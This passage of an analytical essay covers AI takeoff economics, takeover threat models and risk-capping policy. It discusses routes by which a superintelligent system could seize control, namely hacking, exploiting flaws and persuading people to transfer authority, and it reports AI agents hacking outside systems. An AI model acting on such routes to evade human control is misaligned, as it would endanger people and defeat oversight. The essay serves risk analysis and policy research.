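With σ = 0.5, a thousand times as much labour only doubles research effort. This column is Amdahl's law with a slow share of 50%. If computing power had a weight of 10% instead, the limit would be a tenfold increase, so research can speed up a lot even when labour and computing power are complements.

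Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for runaway growth once AI can replace human researchers completely and the number of computers stays fixed. If σ is above 1, runaway growth requires r, the return to research, to be above 1, as before. If σ equals 1, it requires r times the weight on labour to be above 1. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, r is divided by three, the correction that Ho and Whitfill described. If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

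### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If computers can easily replace staff, a company should buy many more computers per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If σ = 2, for example, a company uses four times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to that price.

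Their first estimate, based on raw computing power, was 2.58, which implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so they measured how many such experiments a company could run and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

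The estimates disagree because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of a calculation falls to a quarter but the largest models need 40 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout this period. If computing is measured in calculations, they seem to have switched to it as it got cheaper, as people do with substitutes. If it is measured in experiments, they spent more and more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

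Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to learn how companies trade experiments against staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two sources may define research differently, and an error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect σ. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

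The later paper leaves the value of σ open and estimates how much AI research productivity rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It roughly calculates that productivity has to rise by at least 15% per point for acceleration to sustain itself, and that it has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The authors think this figure has been increasing recently, so the result is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but only weak evidence about whether one could start next year.

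A survey in OpenAI's November report provides a little more evidence. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. If these losses are equally bad and σ is 1, computing power has a weight of about 59%, not far from the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used. But the survey can't show whether σ is 1, and people often misjudge hypothetical trades.

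*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It notes that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that further research might improve these predictions. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a lab could run a thousand times as many with the same computers. Whitfill and Wu's model keeps this fraction fixed, although a large AI workforce might work on reducing it.

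Training may be harder to shorten. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at recent estimates and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But training a leading model can take three months or more, so a single run would then take as long as two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. Labs could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

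### Luuk's six conditions for a sudden catastrophe

Slow steps could also come after the first superintelligent system, between its creation and any large effect on the world. Luuk lists six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
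3. If it doesn't, it quickly learns the rest.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control.
5. That knowledge and control make it able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It quickly misuses this ability.

The second and third conditions are alternatives, so multiplying all six probabilities would give too low an answer. If there is a 20% chance that existing knowledge is enough, and a 10% chance of learning the rest quickly if it isn't, the chance of having the knowledge in time is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28%. The fifth condition follows almost by definition in Luuk's model. Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions being met, for example if an experiment accidentally runs out of control, or if the catastrophe unfolds over months instead of days.

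The conditions allow three main routes. In the first, a dangerous device already exists, and the system only has to get past whatever stops it from using the device. In the second, every step is digital, so the system can learn by trial and error at computer speed and gain control by hacking. In the third, the system has to invent something physical, such as a new pathogen. Luuk argues that the third route can't be fast, because the system would have to wait for experiments. Making a possible drug, for example, takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

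### How much can intelligence speed up a search?

Luuk supports this argument with a formula for how much faster a more intelligent system would make discoveries. Suppose a researcher has a list of hypotheses, of which a share q are productive. With probability b, the researcher picks the best one, which always works. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability q. The chance that any one test succeeds is therefore b + (1 − b)q, and the average number of tests before a success is 1 divided by that chance. If two researchers score b₁ and b₂ and each test takes the same time, the first is faster by a factor of

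M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)q] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)q]

Luuk scores a superintelligent system at 0.9 and an ordinary researcher at 0.1.

| Share of productive hypotheses (q) | Tests per success at 0.1 | Tests per success at 0.9 | Speed-up (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Almost 0% | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |

Intelligence doesn't help when every hypothesis works, and it helps most when almost none do. As q approaches zero, M approaches b₁/b₂, so the superintelligent system can be at most nine times as fast.

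Luuk tested the formula with a simulation in which agents search through 100 real hypotheses, often mixed with useless ones. Some hypotheses become available only after others have succeeded, and the value of one can depend on which others the agent has already accepted. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and recorded how long each agent took to make all the progress it could. The first two scenarios start with 70% of the knowledge, and the other four with 10%.

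| Scenario | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time per test | Average time at 0.1 | Average time at 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting known facts | 0 | 1 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Existing dangerous device | 3 | 1 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approval delays | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval delays | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

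The speed-up rises from 1.8 in the first scenario to 7.5 in the second because the ordinary agent takes 98 units of time instead of 22. The superintelligent agent takes slightly longer too, 13 units instead of 12. A large advantage over people can therefore come from a problem being hard for people, and doesn't by itself mean that anything happens quickly. Luuk calls this a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff through new physical technology. They need problems hard enough for intelligence to matter, but in the physical world those problems also tend to need slow experiments.

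Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one. This result follows mostly from Luuk's assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long.

The approval delays apply to ten hypotheses on which many others depend. Testing one of them takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one. In the digital scenario, delays make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that delays affect superintelligent systems disproportionately, which is true of the ratios because the superintelligent agent takes much less time without delays. But its lead over the ordinary agent grows from 80 units of time to about 95. The delays give people more time to notice what a system is doing, but they don't help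 an ordinary competitor catch up. The simulation assumes that no agent can get around the delays.

### Where the speed limit comes from

The ceiling of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1. If an ordinary researcher scores 0.01 instead, the ceiling is 90. Luuk says the ceiling doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, but that holds only because b stays the same for every problem. A chemist who picks the best candidate one time in ten on a familiar problem might do so one time in a thousand on an unfamiliar one, where a superintelligent system would be most valuable.

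Luuk also tried much lower scores. Against an agent scoring 0.0009, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1,000, and the largest speed-up in the simulation was 82. But the list never had more than 1,000 hypotheses, so even an agent choosing almost at random soon tried them all. A random search among possible drug molecules would take much longer, because there are far more than 1,000 of them.

The agents also test one hypothesis at a time. If a chemist has 100 candidates and each test takes a month, testing them in turn could take more than eight years, while 100 laboratories could finish in a month. Luuk replies that later experiments often depend on earlier results. If the work has ten stages that must happen in order, it will take at least ten months however many laboratories there are. Running so many laboratories also requires money and permission, so the argument again depends on restricting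 control. Both replies are reasonable, but ten months is much faster than the simulation would allow.

Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. A better instrument could make every later test faster, and a well-designed experiment could settle several questions at once. The simulation also assumes that thinking takes no time, so an AI system would gain nothing from thinking a million times as fast as a person. This is reasonable when experiments take months, but not when much of the delay comes from people working out what to do next.

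Luuk concedes that the argument largely does not apply to the digital route, because tests can run at computer speed and there may be no physical barrier between finding a weakness and using it. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside systems in July 2026 needed no new physical technology. AI research is also mostly digital, so slow laboratory experiments do little to limit capability takeoff, though they could delay AI's effects on medicine, manufacturing or weapons. Luuk proposes adding physical barriers to digital systems, such as a key that a person has to turn.

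### Flaws, persuasion and pure reasoning

A superintelligent system might gain control quickly by exploiting a flaw or by persuading someone to give it control. Luuk doubts that finding a flaw would be enough. Luuk also argues that persuading one person would not be enough in a well-designed organisation, because several people have to confirm any transfer of critical authority through a separate channel. Luuk admits that a system making many attempts could defeat weak organisations faster. The argument about persuasion also describes how organisations should work, and companies have an incentive to drop such checks.

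Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might infer much from very little evidence, which would let it skip many experiments. Luuk replies that even brilliant reasoning must be tested before it becomes knowledge, and cites the Higgs boson, a particle physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But a system trying to cause harm may not need knowledge in this strict sense. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been fully tested, because its designers were confident it would work. They did rely on years of laboratory measurements, so the example is much stronger evidence that a system could skip the final test than that it could skip every experiment.

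### When intelligence stops being the scarce input

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more general way to think about these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much a little more intelligence would help with a task, given the other inputs, which include data, the speed of physical processes, and people's laws and habits. In Luuk's simulation, raising intelligence from 0.9 to a perfect 1 makes the agent only 2% to 12% faster, so the marginal return to intelligence is very low at that level.

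Even with slow real-world steps, Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because it can find ways around such limits over time. Clinical trials, for example, are slow partly because many drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives. In a simple trial, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. But a trial that measures ten-year survival still takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it.

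Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It predicts less of a speed-up in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. On the trends it describes, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year after matching human effort, which grows about 4% a year. By Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes 25 times as fast, the total goes 7.4 times as fast. After another year of growth, the rest goes 625 times as fast, but the total goes only 9.9 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires that the share of work that can't be sped up is no more than 10%, or that there is a way to keep reducing it.

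Automated laboratories are one way to speed up the slow steps. In Luuk's physical scenario, every time in the table is proportional to the length of a test. A laboratory that ran tests ten times as fast would cut the ordinary agent's time from 8,753 to about 875, slightly less than the superintelligent agent needs with slow tests. Faster tests would therefore save about as much time as superintelligence does in this model, and a system with both would finish in about 98. Luuk again proposes limiting which laboratories an AI system can use. This could work for one system, but it is harder to apply to a whole industry that makes money from faster research.

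Robots that build more robots could loosen the physical limits much further. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, doubling in number about once a year with present-day technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. A million robots would become a billion in ten years if they doubled every year, or in less than five months if they doubled every two weeks.

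These doubling times depend on every necessary part growing at the same rate. If robots could build everything except their own computer chips, and chip production doubled only every three years, the number of robots would soon double every three years too. Mines, power stations and planning permission could cause similar delays. The yearly doubling is a plausible estimate of what factories could do if nothing else held them back, but the faster figure relies on technology that nobody has built.

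Some slow steps would make a fast takeoff more dangerous without slowing it down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological progress of the last century happening ten times as fast while people still think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

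## How do models turn takeoff speed into a probability of catastrophe?

A faster takeoff gives people less time to prevent a disaster, but it also shortens the period in which a dangerous system could cause one. To compare these effects, economists use a hazard rate, which is the risk of catastrophe per month at a given moment, assuming none has occurred yet.

To find the total danger over a period, they add the monthly hazards together. Twelve months at 0.01 each make a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is slightly lower, at about 11%, because the catastrophe can happen only once. In general,

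P = 1 − e^(−H)

where P is the probability of catastrophe and e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding it. Every 0.69 of cumulative hazard halves the chance of avoiding it, so P is 50% when H is 0.69, 75% when H is 1.39, and 87.5% when H is 2.08.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable situation, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*). A step risk comes from making a particular change, and making the change more slowly doesn't by itself increase the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk would jump and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have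 happened or the superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes.

Models of takeoff include two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger per month from an AI model of a given capability, which has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it exists. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody knows yet.

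Suppose state risk and step risk each contribute 0.69 to cumulative hazard over an 18-month takeoff. The total is 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the same progress takes 36 months and nobody learns anything new about safety, the state contribution doubles because it grows with time, while the step contribution stays the same because it depends only on the progress made.

| Takeoff | State part | Step part | Total (H) | Risk |
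|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, no new safety knowledge | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 18 months | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 36 months, no new safety knowledge | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 87.5% |
| 36 months, knowledge cuts hazard by a third | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 36 months, knowledge cuts hazard by two thirds | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 50% |

The slower takeoff is safer only if the extra time produces enough knowledge to cut hazard by more than a third. That threshold depends on the mix of state and step hazard: it would rise to half if all the hazard were state hazard, and fall to zero if it were all step hazard, so that any useful knowledge would make the slower path safer. Two people who both put the risk at 75% could therefore disagree about whether to slow down.

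### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this distinction in a model of an AI company:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, and h(F) is the state hazard at each level of capability. Multiplying the step hazard, k(F), by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

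The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Research is also ten times faster with the AI available at the end of the takeoff than with the one available at the start. Progress therefore accelerates, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half.

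The main numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that governments could cap the existential risk that each leading company may take, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. "For the sake of example", it assumes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Takeoff here runs from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group guesses that a cap could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each took a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54, or a 42% risk.

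The forecasters call even this cap of 1% a month "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the forecasters think keeping risk below the cap might be extremely difficult when AI is changing so quickly.

The estimate of how much safety research helps is even weaker. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces hazard, and works backwards from the 40% guess. Gan assumes the 40% would result from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share and no growth in computing power. For the pause to lower cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The AI Futures Project's guess was for a system of risk assessments, not this kind of pause, so the 8.3% depends on Gan's interpretation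 as well as on the guess itself.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to enforce two limits at once. The first caps hazard at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second requires each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so takeoff can last at most 30 months. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

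Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe 94% likely within a month. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months available. But if research productivity were below 57% of Gan's fitted value, the reduction would take more than 30 months and no policy could keep both promises.

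That calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay", which has two stages:

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its AI's capabilities.
2. It then follows the original development path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. Safety research gets the rest.

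Both promises hold under this policy if the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of its fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't show whether any policy would work.

At 69%, the risk is 8%. Gan compares this with the 75% risk of going at full speed, but the 75% assumes the full fitted productivity. At that productivity, the risk under learn-then-replay is only 2%, so it is fairer to compare 2% with 75%. Gan's comparison understates how much the policy reduces risk in the model.

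Customers get no service until month 30, and Gan estimates that this loses them 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is this small because most of the value comes later, when the company has far more computing power and better AI. If the regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and a risk of 8% would remain.

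The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. A company with no customers for two and a half years would have trouble paying for that growth unless investors or a government funded it. The policy depends on the growth, since the company can restart with a small share of its computing power only because the total has quadrupled.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard is also a weak limit on total risk by itself. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

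### When should the extra time come?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff. Its forecasters argue that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that smarter AI systems would make each extra month more useful for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, earlier months are worth more. The value of a short pause is

(safety knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

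At the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual share, each month of pause removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard (0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002). By month 15.9 this benefit has fallen to zero, because the current model is already dangerous to keep running and little of the total hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

The disagreement over when to pause depends on whether strong models make safety research more productive and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, it is still best to start a 12-month pause immediately. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless along the way, the best time to start is month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, so starting too early is a fairly small mistake in this model.

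Slowing down can also raise the risk. Suppose safety research achieves nothing, and a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the risk rises from 75% to about 80%. The increase is smaller than in the simple example partly because most of the delay comes at low levels of capability, where the monthly risk is small.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company restarts with more computing power and passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. This result assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous per unit of capability than a gradual one. The AI Futures Project, however, worries that computing power left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

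### Which results survive different inputs?

The 75% figure is much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The length of takeoff is also very uncertain, as the estimates from research returns showed. The table gives the lowest productivity of safety research, as a share of the fitted value, at which a regulator can keep both promises.

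| Scenario | Needed by any policy | Needed by learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 57% | 69% |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% | 57% | 69% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months | 50% | 59% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 22% | 64% |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes useless | 49% | 107% |

The unchanged numbers in the second row are less reassuring than they look, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, to 1% a month for the whole industry when the full-speed risk is 25%. With a 36-month takeoff, the policy can succeed with less productive research, but customers lose 43% of five-year value instead of 13% because they wait four years for any service. The last row shows the most serious problem for learn-then-replay. If half of what researchers learn from weak models doesn't apply to strong ones, the policy fails even at the fitted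 productivity.

When the final AI model would be more dangerous than the ceiling allows, a regulator can promise both the ceiling and a deadline only if safety research reaches some minimum productivity. This holds whatever numbers the scenario uses, but the mathematical model can't show whether real safety research is that productive.

### What happens when companies race

A company that slows down alone may lose its market to a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys them all. Each company takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds for the industry, but gets the full benefit of arriving earlier.

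In the same scenario, where the risk at full speed is 75%, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Takeoff lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under the common rule, which lowers the risk to 6%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

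Gan assumed the speed of the race by setting the strength of competition so that companies would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. No strength of competition leads to a 50% share if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The model is therefore stronger evidence that competition can make companies go faster than they would jointly choose than of how much faster they would go.

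One company's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If it almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring more safety research doesn't stop the race either. If every company must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, they all put the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race almost unchanged.

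The common rule would take more than four years longer than the race, without accounting for foreign competitors. If the rule may delay takeoff by only 12 months, the risk is 47%. Comparison with the single-company model shows that the risk depends heavily on how companies use the time. At the fitted productivity, a year's delay leaves a 47% risk if safety research stays at 5% of computing power, about 16% if it gets 25%, and 2% under learn-then-replay.

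### What happens when countries race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind the leader. This follower gets about 80% of its early progress by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries race, the global risk is 80%. A 12-month pause by both, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, for example because its AI can protect everyone. Most of the benefit of pausing depends on that assumption. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until its own takeoff is complete, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

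Rules in one country can also make the world less safe. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower, which has no ceiling, catches up.

An agreement to pause development becomes harder to maintain over time, even if both countries keep to it, because their computing power continues to grow. A country that secretly restarted development later in the pause would advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. This leaves the leader less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries need to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays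 that point to month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

The 18.9-month date is much less reliable than the shrinking catch-up time. It depends on how much each country values survival and strategic control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. It also uses lower probabilities of catastrophe than the takeoff model produces. With the model's own probabilities, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart development, so its threat to restart isn't credible. At a full-speed risk of 25%, an agreement lasts only about three days at the original monitoring cost.

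### Can faster growth make a catastrophe less likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Stopping growth would be safe only if no dangerous technology already existed. A society that stopped now would remain exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

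In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons faster growth could lower the risk of catastrophe. A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also gets richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. The 2025 version adds that growth can bring forward technologies that reduce the danger.

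Suppose a civilisation needs 200 years to pass through a dangerous period, with a state hazard of 0.2% a year and a total step hazard of 0.1. The state hazard adds up to 0.4, so the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 39%. If all technology develops twice as fast, the accumulated state hazard halves to 0.2, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.3 and the risk falls to 26%. The faster path would be more dangerous only if rushing more than tripled the step hazard.

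This conflicts with Gan's case for delay less than it seems to, because in Gan's model slowing down also raises total hazard when safety research achieves nothing. The two models differ mainly in where safety comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider growth that speeds up every sector equally, so protective technologies and wealth also arrive sooner. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge depends on the months that pass and the share of computing power spent on it, so faster AI development leaves less safety knowledge at each level of capability. Gan's assumption is closer to the truth if an AI takeoff speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, which could easily happen.

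Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is a much better objection to stopping AI for generations than to pausing it for a year. Gan counts only the danger from AI during a takeoff of a few years, not other catastrophes that could happen while people wait. If those had a hazard of 0.2% a year, a 12-month pause would add only 0.002 to the total, much less than the 0.117 that each month of pausing at the start removes in Gan's scenario. A 50-year delay would add 0.1.

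### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for technological progress underlies many takeoff models, instead asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much existential risk people should accept in return for the economic growth that AI could bring. Gan avoids that question by reporting the loss to customers and the risk of catastrophe separately.

To weigh faster growth against extinction risk, economists need to decide how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) measures this with relative risk aversion, θ (theta). When θ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When θ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. In one of the paper's scenarios, where extinction risk builds up as the economy grows, a planner with θ above 1 accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes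 the economy grow. With θ at or below 1, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount rises with faster growth.

Suppose life at today's income is worth 5 units of wellbeing and extinction is worth 0. With θ = 1, making everyone ten times as rich adds 2.3 units. People would accept an extinction risk of up to 32% for that gain, since a 68% chance of 7.3 units is worth about 5. Making them a thousand times as rich adds 6.9 units, and they would accept a risk of up to 58%. With θ = 2, becoming ten times as rich adds 0.9 units, and no increase in income can add more than 1, so people would never accept a risk above 17%.

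Jones's approach therefore needs values for θ and human life, while Gan's needs the productivity of safety research. Either set of inputs could be badly wrong, but they matter in different cases. In Gan's main scenario, giving up 13% of AI services for five years to avoid most of a 75% risk is clearly worthwhile for almost any θ. If the full-speed risk were 0.1%, a regulator would have to decide how much safety is worth, which is Jones's question.

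## Can capability and risk be measured well enough to use these formulas?

Most of Gan's results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Capability looks easier to measure, because researchers test every leading AI model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. But a growth equation needs one number for capability, not dozens of test scores. Ord explains that getting that number requires people to agree on which skills to count and what scale to use.

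### Which skills, and on what scale?

The choice of skills to measure can change which system scores higher. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index of overall capability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable outscored it in software engineering, 167 to 164. Because much of AI research is programming, someone worried about AI speeding up that research might reasonably call Fable more capable.

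People also disagree about whether test scores are the right thing to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. If system A scores 80% on a test after studying a million examples, and system B scores 70% after studying a thousand, B is probably more intelligent in Chollet's sense despite its lower score.

Even people who agree on how to rank AI systems may disagree on how far apart to place them. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning, ignoring draws. Suppose a chess program starts level with a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year. Its odds of beating the grandmaster are 10 to 1 after 8 years, 100 to 1 after 16 and 1,000 to 1 after 24. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description. This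 weakens Thorstad's use of chess as an example of exponential growth in computing power bringing only linear gains.

Some scales even reach infinity after an ordinary improvement. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that fails at 10% of one-hour tasks averages ten hours between failures. At a 1% failure rate it averages 100 hours, and at 0.1% it averages 1,000. If it stops failing, the mean time is infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 90% to 100%.

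### What survives a change of scale?

The growth exponent, p, changes with the scale used to measure capability. Suppose capability, A, follows dA/dt = kA², so that p is 2. Measuring the same systems by the square root of A makes p 3, and measuring them by the square of A makes it 1.5. Squares and roots never move p across 1, but logarithms can change the kind of growth, so whether progress is exponential or superexponential depends partly on the choice of scale. If A doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. If A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

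Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure. Ord shows that two measures give the same answer as long as each grows without limit whenever the other does. A and its logarithm meet this condition, so if one becomes infinite in 2035, the other does too. Mean time between failures and success rate don't meet it, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Computational efficiency, which economists often use for A, may have the same problem. It has a natural unit, since researchers can compare how much computing power two programs need for the same job. But Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Efficiency could then go to infinity while some important skills stayed below human level.

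Claims about order and dates, such as "AI will outperform the average engineer on this test by 2028," are the safest because they don't depend on which capability scale is used. "AI will be twice as capable by 2028" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Whether halving a system's capability reduces danger as much as halving its access also depends on the scale, just as the product of rank scores depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks.

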